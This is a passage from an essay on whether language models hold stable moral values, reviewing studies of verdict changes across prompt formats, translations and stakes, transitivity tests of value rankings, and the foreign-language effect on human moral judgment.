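A model's preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the outcomes aren't balanced across the labels. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*) reexamined an earlier study that gave language models driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The software that generated the dilemmas had not balanced the options. In dilemmas between old and young people, choosing "Case 1" saved the old 6,385 times and the young only 2,071 times. Llama 2 7B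 tended to choose Case 1, so it seemed to favor the elderly.

Oh and Demberg generated 50,000 balanced dilemmas and presented them to four open models in 16 formats. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 percent of Llama 2 7B's choices, 38 percent of Mistral 7B's, 36 percent of Llama 3 8B's and 20 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama 3.1 70B, the most robust of the four, made the same choice in all 16 formats only 12.6 percent of the time. One combination of changes reversed nearly 97 percent of Llama 2 7B's valid answers. Random answers would have changed about half the time, so chance does not explain the result. The model mostly chose Case 1 in the original format and always chose (B) in the new one.

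Some of these changes must be due to chance, because Oh and Demberg set the temperature to 0.6. Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how many. Putting a pair of vertical bars between the instructions and the dilemma changed 10.9 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices. That figure includes changes due to chance, so chance probably accounts for not much more than half of the 20 percent that changed when the labels did.

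The content of the dilemma also mattered. Swapping the two scenarios, under either set of labels, changed Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 4 percent of cases when the only difference between them was whether humans or pets would die, and in 76 percent when it was whether men or women would die. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. On gender, though, the result may only mean that the model is indifferent, which many people would think is the right attitude. If it has no preference but has to choose, the format may well determine its choice.

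Khan and colleagues found similar instability at temperature 0 in larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They were testing three assumptions researchers make when they use surveys to measure a model's cultural values.

The first assumption, stability, is that trivial format changes don't affect the results. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in a model's answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries, so format alone could shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

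They also asked the models to judge pairs of job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the models' preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but almost none on their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). However, asking for reasons is a more substantial change than reversing a scale, and a person might also answer differently after having to think about it.

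The second assumption, extrapolability, is that a model that agrees with a culture on some issues will agree with it on others. The models answered a survey as if they lived in each of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by the models' answers. Groups based on only a few of the survey's six cultural dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. But real people's answers gave much the same result, so the problem isn't specific to language models.

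The third, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. Khan and colleagues found that the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Using software to optimize the prompts for this task reduced the ratio to 1.94, so a model imitating a country was still further from that country's answers, on average, than another country was.

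None of these experiments changed the language, but they provide a baseline for step (2). If relabeling the options in English changes a fifth of a model's choices, and translating the question also changes a fifth, the translation result isn't evidence of an effect specific to language.

Khan and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it ranked 11 countries unequally. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A study that forces a choice in two languages might find a flip where the model would have chosen a neutral answer in both.

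### Mistranslation and connotation

A model can reverse its verdict between languages without being inconsistent if the translation changed the question. Differences in connotation are a harder problem than outright translation errors, because two words can describe the same act but suggest different attitudes toward it. A translator might translate the parents' "ultimatum" with a word that sounds like blackmail or one that sounds like a firm condition, and could defend either choice.

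Back-translation, which Agarwal and colleagues used, catches missing sentences and wrong words but misses errors that the return translation undoes. For example, if software translates "white lie" word for word into a language without the idiom, readers of that language may be puzzled, but the phrase will probably return to English intact.

Researchers can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to pieces of text so that similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Researchers can do this for thousands of stories, but it's hard to know what score is high enough. When Farid and colleagues translated a dictionary of moral words and then translated it back, the average similarity to the original ran from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi. Two sentences about the same people and events can also score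 highly when one says that the girlfriend must take the test and the other says that she may. Li and colleagues report that their higher-scoring set of translations produced larger changes in the models' judgments, which isn't what we would expect if poor translation were causing the changes.

Native speakers are better at noticing a misplaced "may". Farid and colleagues had them compare several translation systems on a sample of the data, checking whether each preserved the scenario's meaning and the action the model had to judge. But reviewers can read only a limited number of scenarios, and someone who has just seen the original may read its meaning into an unclear translation.

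Labat and colleagues avoided machine translation by using the European Values Study, a long-running survey whose questions human translators had prepared for many countries. They still found errors in the files that matched questions across languages. Some questions had no counterpart, and others were matched to the wrong part of the same question. They repaired the files, kept 142 questions in eight languages, and tested 24 of those questions. The languages are all European, and the questions are short statements of opinion, such as that work is a duty toward society, rather than detailed cases. They acknowledge that they didn't paraphrase the questions, so they can't tell how much the exact wording mattered.

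Another solution is to avoid translation. Farid and colleagues tested models on UniMoral, a collection of dilemmas that people wrote and judged separately in each of six languages. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers argue that translation therefore can't be the main explanation for the differences between languages. That seems right for accuracy, but it doesn't show that a model changes its verdict on the same case, because the dilemmas may differ from one language to another.

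None of these methods fully deals with connotation. Stating outright whatever the story leaves open may work better. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how acceptable models rate various actions when asked in nine languages. The ratings differed more between languages when a story contained ambiguous cues about local institutions. When the story stated the same information explicitly, the differences shrank to about the level of stories that didn't mention institutions. This may be because a model fills gaps with whatever is typical in text in that language. For the story about shared showers, a researcher could say in both versions which country the family lives in. If the verdicts then agreed, the missing fact would explain the original flip.

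### Poor comprehension

Even when a translation is accurate, a model may answer inconsistently because it doesn't understand the question. Oh and Demberg's study has a good control for this, although they used it in only one language. They gave the models cases in the same format as the dilemmas but with an obvious answer, in which the car either kills the pedestrians or swerves and spares them. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 99 percent correct with the "Case" labels and 94 percent with the letters. It clearly understood the task, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation of its inconsistency on the dilemmas. Llama 2 7B got only 51 percent with the letters, no better than guessing, so its answers to the dilemmas in that format are very weak evidence of what it values.

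Testing the same easy cases in Hindi or Swahili would help separate weak language skills from changed values, but it would not be enough. A model can know the words for "kill" and "spare" and still miss the implications of the pregnant girlfriend being a recovering addict. A stricter control would be to ask factual questions about each story, such as who wanted the test and why, and count only verdicts on stories the model understood in both languages.

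Researchers could also check whether moral verdicts flip more often than answers to equally difficult factual questions. Farid and colleagues found rates of 18 to 21 percent for moral verdicts, similar to those in Ohmer and colleagues' test of sentence meaning. The models and tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but these results give no reason to think that moral verdicts are especially likely to flip.

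Farid and colleagues' UniMoral results make the comprehension problem look worse. If translation doesn't explain the low scores in Hindi and Arabic, weak comprehension is an obvious alternative.

A model that doesn't understand a question may still answer it consistently. Oh and Demberg suggest that models tend to fall back on the same label when they can't make a judgment, and such a model would seem perfectly consistent if a researcher only repeated the question. The Hindi score of 0.32 may be a sign of this. If there were two options and each was correct half the time, a model that always picked the same one would score 0.33 on that measure. The similarity could be a coincidence, which researchers could test by moving the correct answers around.

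### What an accident says about values

Showing that a flip was an accident doesn't always help someone who thinks the model has stable values. Suppose a model condemns the parents 70 percent of the time in both English and Chinese. Its verdict would also change if it were asked repeatedly in English, so translation isn't the cause, but the model still has no settled verdict on the parents. If chance explains the flip, step (2) fails, but the broader suspicion that the model is unstable gains support, at least about this case. The same is true if the flip came from how the options were labeled. That is arguably worse, because whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)" has no bearing on how the parents behaved.

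A model may answer differently in Hindi because it understands the language poorly. This is a serious problem for people who want moral advice in Hindi, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has values, since even someone with firm convictions can misread a story. A difference caused by mistranslation is even weaker evidence, because the model may have answered two different questions consistently.

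The evidence for step (2) is strongest where a flip persists under several of these controls. GPT-4's reversal on Rajesh is one of the better examples. Neither chance nor option order can explain it, because at least one of the reversals was in Spanish, Arabic or Chinese, and GPT-4's answer never changed within any of those languages. Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation if the language was Spanish, in which GPT-4 could apply a stated policy almost as accurately as in English, but it is more plausible if the language was Chinese. A difference in connotation is also possible, because back-translation wouldn't show whether a "vegetarian neighborhood" suggests something different in each language.

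Labat and colleagues used different controls, human translations and every possible order of the options, and the answers to some questions still depended on the language. The most consistent models they tested were fairly large and handled these languages reasonably well. Step (2) is therefore probably true of some flipped verdicts, but we can't tell how many from the raw flip rates.

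## How much consistency a value requires

According to step (3) of the translation argument, anyone who holds a value applies it the same way to the same case in any language. Moore and colleagues assume something similar, but they also asked 165 people some of their English questions. The large models were at least as consistent as these people, and both groups were inconsistent about euthanasia. If holding a value required perfect consistency, many of the participants would have no values about euthanasia either. It must therefore require less, and how much less depends on what it is to hold a value.

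### Values and verdicts

A value gives a judge a reason for or against an action, and a verdict is what the judge concludes after weighing all the reasons. In the paternity story, the girlfriend's claim to fair treatment is a reason against the ultimatum, and the parents' interest in knowing whether the child is their grandchild is a reason for it. Two judges, or one judge on different days, can care about both and reach opposite verdicts.

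A verdict can also change because the model assumes different facts. A model that assumes the girlfriend has nobody else to turn to will judge the ultimatum more harshly than one that assumes her parents will help, even if both give her welfare the same importance. Or a model may weigh the same considerations differently in two languages. Its priorities then differ between the languages, but it still holds each of the values.

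Some changes are harder to reconcile with holding a value. Suppose you add to the story that the parents supported their other son's girlfriend without asking for a test. Anyone who values fair treatment should then judge them at least slightly more harshly. If a model did so in English, but in Chinese the new detail made no difference or made the parents look better, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't treat unfairness as a fault when it answers in Chinese. A reversal between languages on a case where nothing counts in favor of the act, such as torture for fun, would also be good evidence against a stable value.

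A researcher could test for a stable value by changing one consideration at a time in each language and checking whether the probability of each verdict moves in the right direction. Most translation studies instead compare verdicts on a single version of each dilemma. Dilemmas suit this purpose badly because researchers choose them for their conflicting considerations, and we learn least about any one value from a flipped verdict in such cases.

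A model can also pass the translation test by giving the same verdict in both languages while applying different values. It might condemn the parents in English for treating the girlfriend unfairly and in Chinese for putting their family's unity at risk.

### Holding a value in part

Calling a value a standing disposition takes a side in a philosophical debate about attitudes, meaning states such as believing that it will rain, wanting a plum or valuing a marriage. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that having an attitude mainly consists of tending to act, think and feel in ways people regard as typical of it. Someone who values their marriage will probably say so. They will also spend time working through tensions, make some career sacrifices, and feel alarmed if their spouse seems to be losing interest.

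A person who tends to interpret colleagues' remarks charitably may fail to do so when half asleep or in a foul mood. Schwitzgebel allows that such failures could be the majority, as long as something abnormal explains them. Counting how often a model's answers change between languages is therefore not enough to show that it lacks a value, because something abnormal may explain some of the changes. Poor comprehension of Swahili looks like a reasonable excuse for a different answer in Swahili. A different answer in Chinese is harder to excuse if the model is fluent in Chinese and a company offers it to Chinese speakers, since answering in Chinese is then part of its normal work.

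Schwitzgebel also describes people whose reactions conflict without any excuse. Alfred, a regional manager, owes his position partly to the help of an older colleague, Bertie. He will react gratefully if Bertie turns up looking rumpled and insecure, but ungratefully if Bertie looks sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful. He thinks that once we have described how Alfred reacts in each situation, there is no further fact about what Alfred's attitude is.

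A model that reliably sides with the girlfriend in English and with the parents in Chinese is a lot like Alfred. On Schwitzgebel's account, it partly values equal treatment, and the most accurate way to state its values is to describe which side it takes in each language. Step (4), that the model doesn't hold the value, would then be too strong, and so would the claim that it does.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but behave as if they thought otherwise, and he treats them as in-between cases too. A model's verdict on a story about strangers is more like a sincere statement than like conduct. If Schwitzgebel is right, what the model does when it acts for someone matters at least as much as its verdict. The models Didenko and colleagues tested chose the freer option much less often when acting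 than when judging, so a model could pass every translation test and still only partly hold the value it expresses.

His account also includes tendencies to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on this view a system with the right behavior and thinking but no experiences would be only a borderline believer. The same presumably applies to valuing, so if language models have no experiences, no amount of consistency would make them fully hold a value. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that attitudes depend on experience. They argue that if aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

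### Values as a way of predicting behavior

Interpretationists think that a system has an attitude if attributing it makes sense of the system's behavior as a whole. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, says that a system is a true believer if its behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" when you treat it as a rational agent. To do this, you work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best gets it what it wants.

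Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, so he expects some inconsistency. But the patterns he has in mind should survive small disturbances. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him describing these patterns as absorbing variations that "might as well be considered random". If a value is a pattern of this kind, it should also absorb a change of language. This somewhat supports step (3), but only in a version that tolerates exceptions.

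A model makes too many exceptions to a value when attributing that value to it no longer improves our predictions. In Li and colleagues' study, a model's English verdict matched its Chinese one in about 63 to 84 percent of cases, but agreement at that level doesn't by itself show that attributing a value helps. The attribution has to predict verdicts better than a simple rule does. If a model judges the narrator "not wrong" in 80 percent of stories, someone who always guesses that verdict will be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the model's values.

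Sometimes a much cruder rule predicts a model's choices better than a value does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, for Dennett, attributing attitudes to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. In one of Oh and Demberg's formats, Llama 2 7B mostly chose the option labeled (B), and the rule "it picks (B)" predicts those choices better than any claim about whom the model wants to save.

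Someone who knows that a model favors equality in English and family loyalty in Chinese can still predict its answers, but each added condition makes attributing values to the model less useful. If we needed a separate list of values for every language and every way of labeling the options, the lists would be no more useful than a table of the model's past answers.

Donald Davidson's version of interpretationism makes the translation argument harder to state. He held that an interpreter has to work out together what a speaker believes and what their words mean. The interpreter does this by following a principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, we should interpret people as mostly consistent and mostly right about the world around them.

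Suppose a model condemns an "ultimatum" in English but accepts its usual Chinese equivalent. A charitable interpreter might conclude that the two words mean slightly different things to the model, and that its values are the same in both languages. Step (2) should rule out mistranslation before step (3), but if Davidson is right, we can't completely settle the translation without assuming something about what the model values. Still, if the model used the Chinese word in the ordinary way everywhere else, it would be implausible to reinterpret the word just to make the model's values consistent.

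*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies interpretationism to language models. On the library view, a model only passes on what people have written, and its words mean what they meant in the original text. This view has trouble explaining cases where a model introduces a new name, because the name has no earlier use to pass on. The paper treats these cases as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They are at most indirect evidence of moral values, since intending to name something requires much less than caring about fairness.

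### What happens inside the model

On representational accounts, an attitude is an internal state that plays a certain causal role, and a model's answers are only evidence of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The state must have content that can be true or be satisfied by events, and it must have causal powers. Our ordinary generalizations about beliefs and desires, such as that people try to get what they want, must also be largely true of it.

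They argue that some AI agents easily meet all three. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls each resident. Software stores each resident's goals and observations as English sentences and gives the important ones back to the model when it plans the next day. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went around town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. The stored sentence had content and affected what the agent did. This argument doesn't directly cover a language model that only answers questions, because such a model has no such file of goals.

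Suppose such an agent's file contained the sentence "I want people to be treated fairly", and we gave the agent the paternity story in English and then in Chinese. The sentence would be the same both times, but the verdicts might differ. We could then delete the sentence and ask again in both languages. If the agent became less sympathetic to the girlfriend in both, the stored value was affecting both verdicts, and something else explained the difference between them. If the deletion changed only the English verdict, the value had no influence on the Chinese one.

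With an ordinary model, researchers would have to search the network's internal numbers for a state that plays this role. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this sort of work is necessary because it is hard to understand an AI system without knowing its goals and its picture of the world. The paper distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a person can have while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. A model could perhaps have a lasting commitment to fairness that the Chinese version of a story fails to activate. It could also store two conflicting attitudes and retrieve a different one in each language.

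Schwitzgebel thinks such accounts are wrong to identify beliefs with stored representations. He imagines that a brain scan of a woman named Andi reveals a stored sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. Yet she says they are probably no more than three feet tall at birth, and she is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't believe the stored sentence. By the same reasoning, a stored commitment to fairness that never affected a verdict wouldn't amount to valuing fairness. Fodor's third condition probably rules out such extreme cases, so representationalists also expect some consistency, even if they can't say exactly how much.

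Consistency is not enough for a value either, as an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests. Quinn imagines a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, a case Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention in connection with compulsive desires. The man's behavior is perfectly consistent, but it would be odd to say he values having radios on. Similarly, a model that condemned every broken promise in all 107 languages of the trolley study might not value keeping promises.

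### When the language is a reason

The best defense of step (3) appeals to the reasons for a verdict. If breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of what someone promised and who was relying on it. The language used to describe the episode later doesn't change those facts, so a judge whose verdict depends on the language is responding to something other than the reasons. Libert and colleagues build this idea into their definition of a coherent policy. They add that the principles or norms a system is meant to follow determine which differences are relevant, so a difference of language can matter only if those principles or norms make it relevant.

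This defense is hard to fault as an account of how an ideal judge would behave, but it is less convincing as an argument about who has values. A verdict can depend on both the reasons and something irrelevant. A teacher who grades a little more generously after lunch, for example, may still care about good writing, and her grades may still mostly reflect it. The defense also doesn't apply to exact ties, where the reasons permit either verdict.

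The language of a question can also affect the right answer. Someone who asks in Japanese whether it is rude to leave a restaurant without tipping is probably asking about Japan, where tipping is unusual, while someone who asks in English may well be asking about the United States. A model that answers no in Japanese and yes in English may be applying the same value, consideration for the staff, in two settings. Similarly, good advice about whether to report an abusive employer depends on which country's laws protect the person asking.

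Moore and colleagues mention a different kind of exception. If someone uses a model to simulate the users of a social media platform, its answers ought to vary as those of real users would. These answers would not tell us much about the model's own values, though.

To test whether a model uses language only as a clue to the setting, a researcher can state the setting in the prompt. If the prompt says that a family lives in Chengdu and the model's verdict on them still depends on the prompt's language, assumptions about the setting can't fully explain the difference.

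The model's verdict in the paternity story is hard to excuse in this way. It depended on the language the model reasoned in, even though the language of the story would be a better clue to where the family lives. The instruction to reason in Chinese might suggest that the reader is Chinese, but who the reader is doesn't affect whether the parents behaved badly.

A more defensible version of step (3) would be that anyone who holds a value gives it some weight in every language they understand well, unless the language is evidence that the case differs in a relevant way. A model can meet this requirement and still give different verdicts in different languages. Two recent studies test a similar requirement without translating anything.

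### A test of whether models rank values

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' moral choices are transitive. If a model judges A to be worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A to be worse than C. If it instead judges C to be worse than A, no ranking of the three fits all its judgments.

Wasson and colleagues took seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity) from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgments. They used six groups of sentences, from the most severe violations to the mildest. Each group had one sentence per principle, describing someone who violates it. A model read two sentences from a group and gave the number of the worse violation. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so six groups, two orders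 of presentation and five models produced 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

They checked each set against three standards. Under the first, a single ranking must exist such that, in every pair, the model gives at least 50 percent to the violation that ranks as worse. The second raises this to 90 percent. The third allows the model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice. Some invented examples with three violations show how the standards differ:

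| A over B, % | B over C, % | A over C, % | One ranking | One ranking at 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | yes | no | no |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | no | no | yes |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | no | no | no |

The second row fails the mixture standard because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A model that drew only on such rankings would always choose A over C. In any mixture, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1, although a mixture over seven principles must also meet further conditions.

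Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a single ranking, 8 of them at the 90 percent level, and 13 fit a mixture. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking, 6 of them at the 90 percent level. DeepSeek V3.2 followed with 9, none at the 90 percent level. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models other than GPT-5.2 don't yet show the structure needed to judge their moral competence.

The models look better when compared with chance. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to choose between the members of 21 pairs fit a ranking, so random choices would pass the first standard about once in 416 sets, while the models passed in 60 percent. That standard also penalizes near ties heavily, since a loop of three 51 percent preferences counts as a failure just as a loop of three 99 percent preferences does.

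But some of these rankings may come from the order of the sentences. A model that always chose the first sentence would produce a perfectly transitive ranking if the principles always appeared in the same order. Reversing each pair tests for this, and it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. This measure is strict because it counts even two neighboring principles trading places, but some of the changes were much larger. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast produced perfectly transitive rankings in both orders. In the first, the worst violation was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, followed by a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. With the order reversed, these came second to last and last, and the worst was a man canceling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

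When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit nearly the same single ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Most people also rank physical care above loyalty. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues call it an artifact of averaging. Averages call for caution here because the average of several sets that fit a mixture must also fit a mixture, and the average of sets that don't fit may fit anyway.

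But it may not be only an artifact. Averaging the two orders cancels any position preference, so it could uncover a ranking that the preference was hiding. Averaging the six severity groups is more questionable because it pools judgments about different acts. The researchers did both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, it would be surprising if four separately trained models had arrived at almost the same ranking by accident.

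The shared ranking may reflect the severity of the acts more than the principles they violate. In every severity group, human raters had judged the physical care violation to be worse than the loyalty violation. In the most severe group, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, while a US ambassador in Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans. A model that judges the boy's act to be worse may put care above loyalty, or it may just recognize that killing cats is worse than telling a joke. The second explanation would still be some evidence that the model responds to moral content.

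It is also possible to hold values without ranking them consistently, and people's moral judgments shift with the order and wording of questions too. The reversals are good evidence that these models don't have stable priorities, at least when they answer without reasoning first, but much weaker evidence that the models have no values.

### A test of whether choices follow the stakes

Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. Besides the chemical leak scenario, one had a customer support agent decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and another had an agent at a financial company decide whether to answer a question about data policy or just link to the policy. Each scenario had two defensible actions. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and raised one morally relevant quantity in five steps. For example,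 the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each combination 100 times.

One paper sets four conditions for a coherent policy. Stability requires a model to take an action at the same rate across paraphrases. Monotonicity requires that rate to stay level or move in one direction as the stakes rise. Decisiveness requires the model not to choose almost at random. Pareto viability requires it to choose an option that everyone involved prefers and every relevant authority permits. No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios.

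Of the four, monotonicity comes closest to testing whether a model holds a value. The researchers measured it by dividing the net change in the rate by the total movement, with a correction for chance. If a rate falls from 90 percent to 70 and then to 40, the net change and the total movement are both 50 points, and the score is 1. If it falls from 90 to 40 and then rises to 70, the net change is 20 points and the total movement is 80, so the score before correction is 0.25. Of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, 22 scored at least 0.9. A rate that stays flat also gets a perfect score, so these scores alone don't show that the models cared about the stakes.

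In some cases the models clearly responded to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. It also produced the study's 99-point shift between paraphrases. If that shift proves that the model has no values, something else must explain why it nearly stopped recommending the upgrade when the customer had more to lose. Other models did worse on this scenario. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended the upgrade about equally often at every price, and GPT-5.4's recommendation rate rose again at the highest price.

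Decisiveness is a poor test of values, though it makes sense as a requirement for an agent that people have to rely on. The score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a model takes an action, averaged over the five levels of stakes. A model that acts half the time at every level scores 0. Six of the nine models scored below 0.2 on the data policy question, but a person who sees good reasons for both actions might be just as unpredictable.

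A model can also hold to a principle too firmly. On the data policy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to disclose the details at every level of stakes, even after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. This lowered its score for Pareto viability, but it would be strange to say that the model showed no commitment to transparency. Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for restraint 85 to 90 percent of the time and got almost the same overall score on this scenario, because the conditions don't favor either principle.

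Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' instability. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording of a prompt distorts, or it may have no such policy because predicting the next word makes its verdicts inherently dependent on wording. In the first case, better training might make the model more coherent. In the second, they think training its answers would not be enough, and people would have to control the settings in which they use it. Both explanations fit the results, and three scenarios are too few to show how the failures are related. The researchers suggest connecting each kind of failure to something inside the models, which is also the evidence a representationalist would want.

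## How language and framing change human moral judgement

People also change their moral verdicts when the language of a question changes, and nobody concludes that they have no values. If the translation argument works against language models, it seems to work against many bilingual people too. That consequence is implausible, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false. The obvious candidate is step (3), that anyone who holds a value applies it the same way in every language.

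A defender of step (3) could reply that the people in these experiments didn't hold the values in question, at least not firmly, or that people change their verdicts for an innocent reason that doesn't apply to models. Both replies depend on what the experiments found.

### The footbridge dilemma in a foreign language

People judge some moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language than in their native one, a finding known as the foreign-language effect. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge as a small train approaches five people on the track below. You can save them only by pushing a heavy man off the bridge so that his body stops the train. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) put this case to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. They randomly assigned each person to read it in their native language or in a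 foreign language, which participants had started learning at age 14 on average. Of those who read it in their native language, 20 percent said they would push the man, compared with 33 percent of those who read it in the foreign language.

A second experiment used 725 students, some native Spanish speakers who had learned English and the others native English speakers who had learned Spanish. In their native language, 18 percent were willing to push, compared with 44 percent in the foreign one. The students also judged the switch dilemma, in which they could divert the train onto a track where it would kill one man instead of five. Language made almost no difference to these judgements, with 81 percent willing to divert the train in their native language and 80 percent in the foreign one.

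The switch dilemma helps to rule out guessing. If some students had guessed in the foreign language, the share willing to push would have moved toward 50 percent. But raising that share from 18 to 44 percent would have required about four in five students to guess, and that much guessing would have lowered the share willing to use the switch to about 56 percent.

Both English and Spanish speakers became more willing to push when they read the dilemma in the other language. The share rose from 18 to 40 percent for English speakers reading in Spanish, and from 19 to 47 percent for Spanish speakers reading in English. So the students weren't adopting the values of another culture either. If Spanish brought to mind a culture that cares more about the common good, the Spanish speakers should have become less willing to push when they read in English.

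Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, repeated the test with Italian students, who read the dilemmas in Italian, English or German, and with Chinese students, who read them in Chinese or English. They found the same pattern:

| Experiment | Would push, native language, % | Would push, foreign language, % | Would use switch, native language, % | Would use switch, foreign language, % |
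|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, four countries | 20 | 33 | not asked | not asked |
| Costa and colleagues, Spanish and English speakers | 18 | 44 | 81 | 80 |
| Geipel and colleagues, Italian speakers | 13 | 40 | 54 | 68 |
| Geipel and colleagues, Chinese speakers | 10 | 22 | 56 | 57 |

The Italian speakers' answers to the switch dilemma also differed by 14 points, but with about 100 students that could easily be chance.

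None of these experiments measured a flip rate, because each person answered in only one language, but the averages imply a minimum. If the two groups in Costa and colleagues' second experiment were otherwise alike, at least 26 percent of the students would have given a different answer in the other language. That is within the range of 16 to 37 percent that Li and colleagues found for models between English and Chinese. The comparison is loose because Costa and colleagues picked a dilemma on which they expected language to matter, and because whole classes answered in the same language, so some of the gap may reflect differences between classes. Still, it gives no reason to think people are much more consistent than models.

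### Harmless taboos and everyday rules

*How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) reports on judgements of acts that most people condemn even when nobody gets hurt, such as safe, consensual sex between a brother and sister. Students rated how wrong each act was from 0 (perfectly OK) to 9 (extremely wrong). German speakers averaged 4.9 in German and 3.6 in English, and Italian speakers averaged 6.6 in Italian and 5.4 in English.

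A student who reads a story in a foreign language may assume that it is about foreigners, just as a model may treat a question in Chinese as a question about China. Geipel and colleagues controlled for this in a further experiment by telling 74 Italian students that the stories took place in Italy and involved Italians. The students still judged the acts less harshly in German (6.8) than in Italian (7.7). They also had to translate the stories, and only two mistranslated one. The same students were more lenient in German about everyday wrongs, from selling someone a defective car to not voting in a minor election, rating them 2.7 on average, compared with 2.9 in Italian, on a scale from 1 to 4.

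On average, students who rated incest a point less wrong in German still clearly condemned what they read, and it would be odd to say that they had lost a value by changing languages. The taboo studies are therefore a less direct answer to step (3) than the footbridge studies, in which people gave different verdicts. The results also varied. When Geipel and colleagues tested 78 Italian students of English, language affected the ratings of the two most upsetting stories but not of the other two, which involved an exam and a flag.

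### How large the effect is

Later researchers pooled these experiments with others. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, covered 38 experiments on moral decisions and confirmed that people are more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome when they use a foreign language. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed this effect for personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma, in which the person deciding must use force on the victim.

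The effect is smaller than the early experiments suggested. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations between native and foreign languages. For personal dilemmas the difference was 0.32, which by a standard conversion would raise the share willing to push the man from 18 percent to about 28 percent, rather than to 44. Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas like the switch (0.11) or for judgments of everyday behavior (0.12), so the results on taboos and minor wrongs may not generalize.

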